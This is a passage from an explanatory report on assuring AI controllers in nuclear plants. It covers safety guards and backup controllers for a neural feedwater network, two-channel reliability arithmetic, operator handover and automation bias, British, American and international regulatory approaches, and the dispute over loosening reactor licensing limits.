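2. The network calculates a flow.
3. A limiter keeps that flow between a fixed minimum and maximum, and restricts how fast it can change.
4. The guard predicts the water level that would result. If the backup controller could still keep the level safe from there, the guard sends the network's flow to the valve. Otherwise the backup takes over.
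5. The backup, an ordinary PID controller, starts from the current valve position so that the flow doesn't jump. It stays in control until engineers have found out what went wrong.
6. If the level passes its limit anyway, the separate protection system trips the reactor, using its own sensors.

The guard has to switch to the backup well before the level reaches its limit. Suppose the level must stay above 20 per cent, a bad flow can lower it by half a percentage point a second, and the backup needs 30 seconds to stop the fall. The level could drop by 15 points in that time, so the guard has to switch at 35 per cent. If it reads the level only every ten seconds, it has to switch at 40 per cent.

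*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) gives a formula for the rule in step 4. Let *x* be the present state of the plant, *u* the AI's proposed action and *f*(*x*, *u*) the state that would follow. Engineers also need a function *V* that is zero or negative only in states from which the backup can keep the plant safe. The guard applies

*u*, if *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*)) ≤ 0, and the backup's action otherwise.

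If the plant starts in a safe state, it remains in one at every step, whichever controller acts. This guarantee depends on predicting the next state correctly. Steam generators are hard to predict because extra cold feedwater can collapse steam bubbles and make the water level fall before it rises. A guard whose model left out this effect could switch controllers at the wrong moment. The researchers also verified *V* on a neural-network approximation of the system, not on the system itself.

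A guard also needs a safe state to aim for. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no safety violations in simulated driving tasks with a guard that checked whether the car could still come to a safe stop. A guard that used a neural network to judge the danger made violations less frequent but offered no formal guarantee. Shutting down a reactor is not enough to make it safe, because its fuel still needs cooling. A guard that closed the feedwater valve whenever it could not confirm that an action was safe could cut off that cooling and cause an accident.

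The feedwater network is a favourable case because a conventional controller can replace it. Adelard expects that many AI systems will have no such backup, since owners would normally use a conventional system if one could do the job. The network's inputs are also easier to check, because its dozen readings have simple ranges, whereas nobody can write down the range of pictures that a camera system can handle. Some programs learn from the training data to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but Adelard advises against relying heavily on them, because gaps in that data affect them too.

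### Why one simple channel is worth so much

Suppose that two complex computer systems, or channels, can each trip a reactor, and that each fails once in 100 demands. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10,000 demands. Experiments with separately developed programs have shown that engineers cannot assume independence, because some demands are harder than others and both programs tend to fail on the same ones.

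For example, suppose one demand in 50 is hard, and each channel fails on half of the hard demands and none of the others. Each channel still fails once in 100 demands overall. But both fail together on a quarter of the hard demands, or one demand in 200, which is 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this when one channel is simple enough that it may have no faults. The idea came from Littlewood's work on Sizewell B, where simple hardware backed up a primary protection system whose software had about 100,000 lines of code.

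Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the chance that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the chance that the simple channel B has any fault. If B has no fault, it works on every demand and the reactor trips. If B has a fault, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The system can then fail only if A fails and B has a fault, so

*P*(both fail) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

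If the complex channel, A, has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a demand, and the simple channel, B, has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most 1 in 10,000. We can multiply the two probabilities because B either has a fault or doesn't, regardless of the demand. When A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, but that doesn't change the chance that B has a fault. Engineers can therefore combine a modest test result for A with a belief that B is fault-free. A neural network cannot support that kind of belief.

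The result has several conditions.

- Either channel must be able to make the plant safe by itself.
- "No fault" must mean that B handles every real demand correctly. A program that perfectly follows a wrong specification has a fault.
- The assessor's doubts about the two channels must be unrelated. Suppose there is an even chance that one careless team built both. If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are 2 in 100 for a careless team and zero for a careful one, each averages 1 in 100, but the chance that both channels fail is 2 in 10,000.
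- The formula covers design faults only. Engineers have to add hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks.

Littlewood and Rushby collect the shared doubts into a single number, *C*, the chance that one mistake defeats both channels. They assume that the system then fails every time, which gives

*P* ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

In their example, *C* is 1 in 100,000 and the other two figures are each 1 in 1,000. The total is 1.1 in 100,000, and *C* accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Making each channel ten times better would hardly change the total, so engineers would do better to look for shared mistakes.

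A similar calculation works for a guarded controller. Suppose the feedwater network would send a dangerous flow *f* times a year, and the guard has a 1 in 100 chance of having a fault. The expected number of upsets is then at most *f*/100 a year, so the network can meet its bar of 0.1 upsets a year even if it sends ten dangerous flows a year. By the 3/*T* rule, less than four months without a dangerous flow is enough to support the claim that it sends no more than ten a year, whereas the unguarded network needed 30 years to support the claim that it met the bar.

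Switching controllers can itself cause an upset. If one switch in 100 does, the network can be allowed only about five dangerous flows a year, and the record has to last about seven months. The guard also must not fail from the same faults as the network. If one dangerous flow in 20 comes from a frozen level sensor that the guard also reads, five dangerous flows a year will lead to an upset every four years from this cause alone. *Towards Safe World Models* warns of the same problem when a guard shares a corrupted camera feed with the AI. The feedwater guard could instead use separate flow meters to compare the water entering the steam generator with the steam leaving it.

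### When the AI's failures defeat the protection

The feedwater network's bar of 0.1 upsets a year assumes that the protection system fails in only one in 100,000 of the upsets the network causes. If it fails in one in 1,000, the bar tightens to 0.001 upsets a year.

Stations would need 3,000 reactor-years without an upset, instead of 30, to prove that the network meets the stricter bar. The bar is stricter only because the network and the protection equipment have started to fail together, even though neither has become less reliable.

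A very small overlap is enough to do this. Suppose that 1 per cent of the network's upsets come from a faulty sensor that it shares with the protection system, and the rest have nothing to do with that system. If the protection system fails in one in ten of the upsets caused by the sensor, it fails in about one in 1,000 overall. To regain even half of the original allowance, the owner would have to show that the shared sensor is involved in no more than one upset in 10,000. No station will ever have enough upsets to measure that, so the engineers have to remove the shared sensor.

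The two systems may also be linked in less obvious ways, such as by a shared power supply or shared cooling for their cabinets. A fault in the network's computer could flood a data link that the protection system uses. The network could also put the plant in a condition that the protection engineers never studied. In a conventional design, each steam generator may have its own controller, so one fault usually disturbs only one generator. A single network that controls all four could overfeed two and starve the other two at the same time.

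Engineers can test for this without knowing how often the network fails. In a simulator, they can replace the network with a program that searches for the most damaging commands the valves will accept, and check that the protection system copes with all of them. If it does, they don't have to predict which mistakes the network will make. Otherwise, they can narrow the range of commands the valves accept or add another trip. The test still depends on how accurately the simulator models the plant, but it covers deliberate attacks on the network as well as accidental errors.

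In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the Halden project, an international research programme on people and technology in nuclear plants. He suggests confining an AI controller to limited inputs and outputs, and using conventional safety systems to deal with the consequences if it fails, so that the safety claim can rest on those systems rather than the AI. He also asks what criteria would show that a system is confined, and whether there are common causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

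### Proving that the guard works

A guard is often small enough for engineers to prove that it follows its rules. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) designed a "safety wrapper" for a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. The wrapper sits between the robot's navigation program and its motors. It lets the robot run at full speed at low radiation levels, slows it down above one threshold and stops it above another. In the slow and stopped modes, the wrapper ignores commands from both the navigation program and the human operator.

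The researchers used a model checker, a program that examines every sequence of events a design allows. Their model of the wrapper had only 209 states and 415 transitions between them, or 624 transitions with timing included. The check confirmed that the wrapper always has a possible next step and always responds in the same way to the same events.

The scenario is illustrative, and the researchers leave learned components to future work. But a wrapper that can overrule any navigation program could also overrule a neural network, and the wrapper's proof would not depend on the network's behavior.

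The proof depends on choosing good rules. In the model, the robot stops where it is when radiation becomes critical, but elsewhere the paper describes the same mode as immediate withdrawal. Stopping may leave the robot in the most radioactive part of the store until workers fetch it, while withdrawing requires it to keep moving when its sensors or motors may be failing. People have to decide which is safer, because a model checker can confirm either design.

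Proofs about real programs, rather than models of a design, used to take too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI is rapidly reducing that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs are limited to 239 places where a test can call the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. They show that the programs won't crash, not that they give the right answers.

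In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that the code behind the messaging app Signal protects users' messages in several specific ways. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a separate program checked. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof, that state what the code should do and how the processor works.

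A feedwater guard would need a much shorter specification. One line could require that the flow never drop below half when the water level is under 35 per cent. A proof of the guard's code could justify lowering the estimated chance of a fault from 1 in 100 to perhaps 1 in 1,000, but going much lower would be difficult. When Littlewood and Rushby divided up a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault, they attributed only about a tenth of it to mistakes by the proof tool. They attributed most of the rest to wrong specifications and to gaps between what engineers had proved and what the computer would run. AI makes proofs easier to produce but does not remove those problems. Writing for a company that sells verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck.

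For the same reason, the cheaper proofs help guards, whose rules engineers can state in full, more than the neural networks behind them.

### The operator as a backup

When an AI system has no conventional backup, control has to pass to a person. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) treats this handover as a major hazard and as the main test of whether a reactor is ready for a high level of automation. The failures it lists include the system requesting help too late and the operator taking over without understanding the state of the plant. Sometimes nobody completes the handover. At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, the transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual control was left unfinished, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

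Their study lists hazards but does not measure how often they occur. Driving experiments give some idea of how long people need to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. The designer of a handover has to allow for the slowest people, not the average. Operators also have to work out what is wrong, which takes much longer. Based on the NRC handbook's figures for diagnosis, a supervisor might stop nine in ten failures that leave ten minutes to act, but hardly any that leave 40 seconds.

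Even these figures apply only when something alerts the crew. People who supervise a reliable machine often stop checking it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, and half of them had a computer that pointed out events they needed to respond to. When the computer missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although other instruments showed that it was wrong.

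Trained reactor crews should do better than students, but the result shows how weak this kind of protection can be. If an operator caught 59 per cent of the feedwater network's failures, the network could be allowed 0.24 failures a year instead of 0.1. The guard with a 1 in 100 chance of a fault raised the allowance to several a year.

People can become worse at supervising a system when it is reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to watch an automated engine monitor while they did other tasks. They noticed about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. An excellent feedwater network might fail once in ten years, so the operator on duty may never have seen it fail.

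That operator may also be out of practice. Bye asks whether people who have only ever monitored and reviewed will be able to intervene. Some evidence comes from medicine, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who look for growths in the bowel, some of which can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of examinations done without it afterwards. The study was not a controlled experiment, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop, but it is a warning for any station that expects its operators to take over from a machine.

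Bye's "wild idea" is for a language model to mix good and bad advice at random, so that operators have to stay alert. The experiment with the engine monitor gives this some support. But bad advice would itself be a hazard in a working control room, so a training simulator would be a safer place to do this. The station could also have operators control the feedwater by hand at regular intervals.

For many tasks, it is better to have the operator decide and the AI check. Adelard suggests an AI that alerts the operator when the two disagree, particularly in complex, frequent or monotonous work. The operator keeps practising, and a silent failure of the AI leaves the station roughly as it was before the AI was installed. This doesn't work for feedwater, because the valve needs adjusting too often for anyone to do it by hand all day. There, the station should base its safety claim on the guard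 and the protection system, and treat the operator as a useful extra. Adelard also warns against using people as a "liability sink", which means holding them responsible for AI failures they have no real chance of catching.

### What tight limits cost

A guard can make a neural network safe by keeping it out of use almost all the time. The table uses the feedwater guard from earlier, which switches to the backup when the water level falls too low. The backup needs 30 seconds, and one switch in 100 causes an upset. After each switch, the network stays out of use for a week while engineers investigate. The numbers of needless switches are invented.

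| Guard switches at | Time before the level reaches 20% | Needless switches per year | Upsets per year from these | Network out of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50 seconds | 20 | 0.2 | 20 weeks a year |
| 35% | 30 seconds | 4 | 0.04 | 4 weeks a year |
| 25% | 10 seconds | 0.5 | 0.005 | Half a week a year |

The 45 per cent setting is a bad choice, although it looks cautious, because its needless switches alone cause twice as many upsets as the bar allows and the station loses more than a third of the network's benefit. At 25 per cent, the backup doesn't have enough time. The 35 per cent setting works, but it uses up two-fifths of the allowance even if the network makes no mistakes. Engineers could improve on it by making the backup faster or the switch smoother.

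The guard may reduce the network's benefit by more than the lost weeks suggest. A PID controller already does well at steady full power, so the network is probably most useful when power changes quickly or equipment behaves oddly. The level moves around more in those conditions, so the guard is more likely to step in. Restricting the network to inputs that engineers have tested would also reduce its benefit, since Adelard notes that one of AI's main benefits is handling cases it has not seen before, and much of that would be lost. If the remaining benefit doesn't cover the cost of the guard, the station should keep the old controller.

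Owners can avoid much of this trade-off when conventional software can check the AI's work before anyone uses it. For example, an AI could propose fuel arrangements for a reactor's next operating period, and an established physics program could check each one. Adelard argues that such an AI may be acceptable even if it fails very often, because the station needs only one good arrangement.

That holds if the checker is good enough for the number of bad designs it has to reject. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 designs, of which 999 are unsafe, and the checker wrongly passes one unsafe design in 10,000. On average, it passes one good design and 0.1 bad ones, so about one in 11 of the designs it passes is unsafe. If half of the AI's proposals were good, only about one in 10,000 of the designs it passes would be unsafe. An owner who accepts an AI that fails often therefore needs a better checker,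 or a second check by a different method on the few designs that pass the first.

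## What nuclear regulators ask for, and the dispute over their limits

After designing a guard for the feedwater network and working out how reliable the network must be, an owner still has to convince a regulator. Nuclear regulators have numerical limits for whole plants and for conventional safety equipment, but none appears to have set one for AI. The joint Canadian, British and American paper grades AI systems but gives no failure rate for any grade. The owner therefore has to derive the network's bar from the plant's limits and then argue from the evidence that the network meets it, usually with no approved example to copy.

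### Britain leaves the method to the owner

British nuclear law mostly sets goals that owners must meet, such as keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable, and lets them choose how. Inspectors often judge the result against established good practice, but little exists for AI. ONR has therefore tried regulatory sandboxing, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before anyone asks for permission.

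ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) describes a seven-month project with three other regulators and four nuclear companies. They studied the use of image analysis for inspecting welds and for two separate tasks in characterising radioactive waste.

| Task for the AI | Target | What happens to its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sort X-ray films of welds into clear and defective | Find 90% of serious defects, shown with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews films with serious defects and samples the cleared ones |
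| Judge from video how runny a waste sludge is | Get at least two drops right in every set of three | A qualified person decides how full to fill the container |
| Pick out certain items from mixed waste | Match the present manual process, which sends no items to the wrong place | A gamma detector checks the items the AI picks |

The weld target is the industry's existing standard. An AI could demonstrate it by finding 29 serious defects out of 29, because a system that finds only 90 per cent of such defects would find all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 29 is 0.047). This takes far fewer tests than the thousands a protection system needs. The target also allows the AI to miss one serious defect in ten.

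Keeping the AI at that standard is harder. Suppose that 2 welds in 1,000 have a serious defect. At 90 per cent detection, the AI would miss one defect in every 5,000 welds, and at 70 per cent it would miss three. Even at 70 per cent, a radiographer who rechecked 5 per cent of the cleared films would find a missed defect only about once in 33,000 welds, too rarely to notice the drop in detection. The company could notice it much sooner by mixing films with known defects into the AI's daily work. The company also needs to test the AI on sound welds. The developers trained and tested their models only on pictures of defects, so their tests could not measure how often the AI would flag a sound weld.

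In the sorting task, the gamma detector checks only what the AI has picked out, so it can catch a wrongly chosen item but not a missed one. The AI currently detects about 80 per cent of the items, whereas manual sorting has a record of no errors. If 1,000 of these items came down the line, the AI would miss about 200, which would stay with the other waste unless a later check found them.

For each use, the participants drafted part of a mock safety case with three claims: the requirements for the system are clear enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. The third claim is unusually demanding for AI because a change in the data can alter the system's behaviour even if nobody modifies the system. ONR suggests assessing the impact of each change to decide how much the owner has to check again. That would save work after a change such as a camera replacement,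 but it may not help much after retraining, which ONR's consultants found can affect a model's behaviour on every input.

ONR also expects owners to understand the AI they buy. A supplier may want to keep its training data secret, but the owner remains legally responsible for the plant and needs enough evidence to judge the model. Few people in the nuclear sector have the skills to do that.

The main conclusion was that ONR had found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with the existing framework. This is much weaker than an approval, because ONR based it on limited information, says it is not a formal regulatory position, and would have an independent ONR team assess any real application. ONR said when announcing the findings that Britain's system is well suited to AI. But a government innovation fund paid for the project, which was meant to speed up the use of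 AI, and no owner has yet taken either use through a full assessment. ONR plans to review progress with the companies in early 2027.

### The United States looks for gaps in its rules

American regulation depends more on detailed rules and on regulatory guides, which describe methods the NRC accepts. In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether these left room for AI. Its report, published in October 2024, covered more than 500 guides, and the NRC summarises the verdict as "generally sufficient", with some areas that need clarification. The NRC's website now lists this work under "super intelligence", the term the agency has been substituting for "artificial intelligence" since a presidential order in September 2026. Both terms cover the same technologies, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page.

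"Generally sufficient" means that the rules seldom forbid AI but often give little help in judging it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Southwest Research Institute, which did the analysis, found possible gaps in 71 guides. The largest group concerns periodic testing and monitoring, where the guides are written as if a person does the work. If a guide calls for a technician to inspect a pump every three months, it may be unclear whether a camera and a neural network can do this instead. The institute also found most guidance inadequate for evaluating calculations that use AI.

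The regulations require physics-based models for calculating emergency core cooling and the resistance of steel to cracking. A neural network trained only on past results probably could not replace either model unless the rules changed.

An NRC working group then considered nine ways to fill the gaps. It preferred various kinds of staff reports and guides, according to *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025). Its least preferred options included new regulations and reliance on industry standards for AI, which do not readily cover the gaps. Dennis also told a public workshop that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to tell whether an application is complete. The NRC encourages owners to meet its staff and share drafts before they apply.

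*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock review that two national laboratories staged to see what a real one might involve. Argonne submitted an application for a program that finds faults in equipment for purifying liquid sodium. The program compares sensor readings with a physics model and calculates how likely each fault is. Reviewers at Sandia rated the application from level 1 to level 4 in five areas. For transparency, level 1 means the system is a black box and level 4 means users have an accurate idea of how it works. For performance, level 1 means performance is unknown and level 4 means the system has been tested with the people who will use it.

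The reviewers then sent detailed questions. They asked how accuracy changes with each input, what happens when engineers remove a faulty sensor, how the owner will set the threshold for reporting a fault, and what would prompt recalibration. It would help an owner to prepare answers to these questions for the feedwater network. However, this review was easier than a review of a neural network controller would be, because the program only gave advice and reviewers could check its physics.

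Vilim and colleagues concluded that the accuracy an AI needs should be based on its effect on system safety, but they left this for future work. Reviewers can use the four levels to separate a careful application from a careless one, but without that step they cannot decide whether finding 95 per cent of faults is enough. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page still listed the review report as a draft in March 2026.

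Other guidance has moved slowly too. In slides from May 2026, the NRC (2026) describes a way to decide how closely to examine systems that monitor the condition of equipment. Staff consider how much the equipment matters to risk, whether the system describes, diagnoses or predicts, what would happen if it failed, and how well proven the technology is. A framework for monitoring that uses machine learning was still in development.

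In November, the NRC asked for comments on draft guidance that could change more at existing plants. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the draft removes wording that seemed to bar owners from using the guidance to make digital changes to reactor protection systems. The draft covers digital equipment in general and does not make a neural network acceptable for protection. But most American plants would need more digital equipment before they could connect an AI controller, so easier upgrades would remove one practical barrier.

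### What the international bodies add

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) ran a similar exercise for several countries. About 30 regulators, plant owners and technologists met in Toronto in October 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They worked on an invented case of an AI that monitors live plant data for anything unusual.

NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* gives two main findings. The first is that the owner needs representative, well-managed data, and a large quantity is no substitute. The second is that explanations of the AI's output should be measurable and auditable, but even good explanations are not enough where a failure could seriously affect safety. For those uses, the participants still wanted several independent layers of protection.

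Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants also considered using such an AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits, which worried them. For example, if a temperature sensor may be wrong by 10 degrees, the operators keep the plant 10 degrees below the limit. An AI that combines many sensors might appear accurate to within 3 degrees, so the operators raise the temperature by 7. If the AI is in fact wrong by 8 degrees, the plant can be 5 degrees over its limit while the screen shows a normal reading. Even though the AI only gives advice, relying on it has removed the margin that used to cover the error. The participants suggested checking the AI against fixed rules or a physics model, or using it only alongside conventional analysis.

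The NEA exercise ended with a request for more guidance, including standards for testing AI and clearer boundaries on where to use it. The IAEA's 2025 report, NR-T-1.26, covers AI systems from design through deployment to maintenance, discussing data at length and risk assessment and explanation more briefly. But it does not meet that request. The IAEA presents it as expert opinion on good practice, without the agreement of all its member states, and directs readers to its existing safety standards for requirements. As of April 2026, the IAEA was preparing another document on the safety and security of AI.

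### The same network in two countries

The differences matter most to an owner with a real application. In Britain, the owner of the feedwater network would grade the network's function, present the two-part case for its software and explain why a conventional controller would not be a better choice. The owner could base most of the argument on the guard, even without a precedent, but would not know until late in the process whether inspectors accepted it.

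In the United States, the owner would first work out whether the existing licence allows the change or needs an amendment, then go through the rules and guides that apply. A guide written with human operators in mind could delay the application for reasons that have little to do with risk. But once the NRC has accepted a method, later applicants can often reuse it. The first owner to apply would therefore do much of the work for the other 93 reactors, so each owner may prefer to wait for another to apply first.

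A high test score alone would not satisfy either regulator. The NEA and IAEA cannot require evidence from anyone, but their reports may influence what national inspectors ask to see.

### The push for looser limits

Plant-wide limits are in dispute, largely because of AI's electricity use. The dispute is about reactors that power AI, and most of it would be the same if those reactors used no AI.

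On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a critical report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, sets out the order's main terms. The NRC must decide on an application to build and run a new reactor of any type within 18 months. It must also review all its regulations, reconsider how it estimates harm from low doses of radiation, and consult the departments of defence and energy about dose limits. A companion order aims to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

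Several changes have followed.

- In January 2026 the NRC published guidance on how its staff can observe, ask questions and give their views when those two departments review new reactors, as Camacho (2026), in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*, reported.
- In April it proposed faster licensing for microreactors, with data centres among the intended users, according to Acharya (2026), in *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*.
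- By July it had proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called possibly the most consequential in a generation. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* presents the overhaul as a step to carry out the president's order.
- On 22 October it made a final rule that lets commercial applicants reuse analyses and test data from the two departments' demonstration reactors, as Patel (2026), in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, reported. Voluntary guidance for those applicants followed on 23 November, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

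In Britain, a government taskforce made 47 recommendations in its Nuclear Regulatory Review of November 2025, and the government accepted all of them in March 2026. They cover more than the level of tolerable risk and the test of gross disproportion. For example, Recommendation 41, which ONR quotes, calls for a national programme to spread digital technology, including AI, through the nuclear industry. The British taskforce mainly questioned how much an owner should spend to remove a given risk, while the American order also questions how large the risk from low doses is.

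Reformers can point to licensing costs. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, a set of slides for an industry meeting, Dave (2026) compares seven years and $500 million for the small reactor company NuScale with goals of 18 months and $10 million. The comparison is a little unfair to the NRC, because its technical review took about three and a half years and much of the remaining time was spent preparing the application. Even so, a company may give up if it has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before it can start building.

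### Delay can also kill

The best argument for reform is that people still need electricity while a reactor waits for approval. Suppose a reactor that would produce 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year opens five years late, and coal plants supply that electricity instead. Based on the American advisory committee's 1980 estimate for coal pollution, the delay would cause between 40 and 800 deaths.

The accident risk looks tiny beside that. A reactor with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people has an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year, or half a death over the five years. Making it ten times safer would save less than half a death in that time, so a safety improvement that delayed the opening for long would do more harm than good.

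Critics can reply that the calculation assumes the risk estimate is right, and the review is partly meant to check that estimate. If a hurried review missed an error that made the accident 100 times as likely, the expected toll would be 10 deaths a year, more than the low estimate for coal. Coal may also be the wrong comparison, because gas and wind kill far fewer people per unit of electricity, and modern filters have made some coal plants cleaner than those of 1980.

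Guerra and Khlaaf also object that a reactor built to supply a new AI data centre may not replace a coal plant at all. The neighbours would then bear the extra risk, and the benefit would be more AI, whose value Guerra and Khlaaf doubt. Reformers would answer that companies will build the data centres anyway and run them on gas if they cannot get nuclear power. Both sides could be right about different projects, so a government that uses this argument should show what each reactor would replace.

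Timing also weakens the case for faster licensing. AI companies have asked for between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, and a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Guerra and Khlaaf note that nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years. A faster licence cannot bring a reactor into service by 2028 if construction has not begun, although reformers also care about the decades after that.

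### How much harm a small dose does

Regulators estimate cancers from low doses with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. At the usual rate of one fatal cancer for every 20,000 mSv, an accident that gives 2 million people 1 mSv each would cause 100 deaths, but it would cause none if doses below 100 mSv did no harm.

If ONR adopted a threshold of 100 mSv, some plants could come well within its limit on accidents with 100 or more deaths without any change to their equipment, because the deaths counted are mostly from low-dose cancers.

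In his order, the president called the model unscientific. The model's opponents argue that evidence of harm below 100 mSv is weak and that cells can repair some of the damage. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that international scientific bodies have repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept the model, and that the alternatives lack good data on people exposed to low doses. They accept that the science is complex and that studies' estimates of the risk range from well below the standard estimate to well above it.

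The evidence does not settle the matter because the predicted harm can be too small to detect. If 100,000 people each receive 10 mSv, the model predicts 50 extra cancer deaths. About 20,000 of the group will die of cancer anyway, and chance could move that number by 250 in either direction, so a study could easily find no effect even if all 50 extra deaths occurred. The lack of clear evidence is therefore a poor reason to assume that there is no harm, and the critics have the stronger argument here. But the model does not determine how much society should spend to prevent those deaths. A reformer who thinks nuclear plants spend too much on tiny doses can accept the model and still object to the spending, as the British taskforce largely did.

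### Who decides, and who checks

Guerra and Khlaaf also object to the NRC's loss of independence. A separate order in February 2025 put the commission's regulatory work under the oversight of the White House budget office. They argue that the departments of defence and energy want reactors built quickly and may lack the expertise to help set radiation limits.

Supporters of the order can reasonably reply that how much risk to accept is a political question, and that an elected president has a better claim to answer it than appointed experts. Khlaaf herself, writing with Myers West, took a similar view of who should choose the thresholds for AI. The critics' position is still consistent if they separate setting the limit from deciding individual cases. A government can set a limit in public, before anyone applies, and leave an independent regulator to judge whether each reactor meets it. If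 officials who want a particular reactor can also influence that judgement, people living nearby have less reason to trust it.

Reusing other departments' reviews raises a similar problem. Under a 2025 agreement, the NRC will focus on new risks when it reviews a design that the Department of Energy has already approved. Suppose each agency's review misses one serious design error in ten. Two full, independent reviews would together miss one in 100, but if the second team skips whatever the first covered, one in ten could get through.

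In return, the NRC gains measurements from a reactor that has run. These can show that the core heats up as the designers predicted, which a paper review cannot. They provide much less evidence about rare accidents. The case is therefore stronger for reusing test data than for reusing conclusions.

### Where the two questions meet

Someone can want faster approval for reactors and still oppose neural networks in their protection systems. Reformers have their own reason to be careful with AI control, because an accident blamed on AI could stop new construction for years. Someone can also think that data centres are a poor reason to build reactors but welcome an AI that inspects welds.

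In a test for the Department of Energy, a tool from Everstar produced a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The department says a team would normally need four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the chapter found it about what one would expect of a first draft.

Guerra and Khlaaf think this misses the purpose of the work. Engineers come to understand a plant by writing the argument for its safety, and a small mistake in that argument can have serious consequences. Supporters can answer that people will still review the draft, and that AI would save several weeks even if checking took a full week. Reviewers can check descriptions and cross-references against their sources, but the reasoning about how accidents could happen is harder to review because nothing in a fluent draft shows which accidents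 it has left out. The NRC also uses AI to help review applications. If the applicant and the NRC rely on similar models, the NRC's model may miss an error that the applicant's model made, which would be a common-cause failure in the licensing process.

Review deadlines could be a problem for a new reactor with a new AI controller. Even if engineers ran the feedwater network throughout an 18-month review without an upset, they could show with 95 per cent confidence only that it causes no more than two upsets a year, which is 20 times its bar. The applicant would have to rely on a guard or a conventional controller, or get the licence without the network and add it later.

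Changing the plant's limits would also change the safety bar for AI inside it. If regulators let the feedwater network add ten times as much to core damage frequency, to speed up construction, the network would be allowed to cause one upset a year. Its owner could then show that it meets this limit by running it for three reactor-years without causing an upset, instead of 30.

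## Setting the bar for power grids, water and railways

A grid company or a waterworks can derive a bar for its AI the same way the owner of the feedwater network does, by starting from a limit on harm and working out the AI's share of it. But the limit is different, and the rest of the system may compensate more or less when the AI fails.

### What differs from a reactor

| | Worst case | Can people undo it? | Safe state | What they can count |
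|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear station** | Large release of radioactive material | Some land may stay closed for decades | Shutdown, as long as cooling continues | Trips and small faults, hardly any accidents |
| **Power grid** | Blackout across a country or more | Power usually returns within days | None for the grid as a whole | Line faults and operators' interventions, few large blackouts |
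| **Drinking water** | Hundreds of thousands of people ill | Staff can flush the pipes within days or weeks | Closing the works while stored water lasts | Continuous quality readings, few outbreaks |
| **Railway** | Collision or derailment with 100 or so deaths | The line reopens within days or weeks | Stopping the train | Delays and missed signals, few major accidents |

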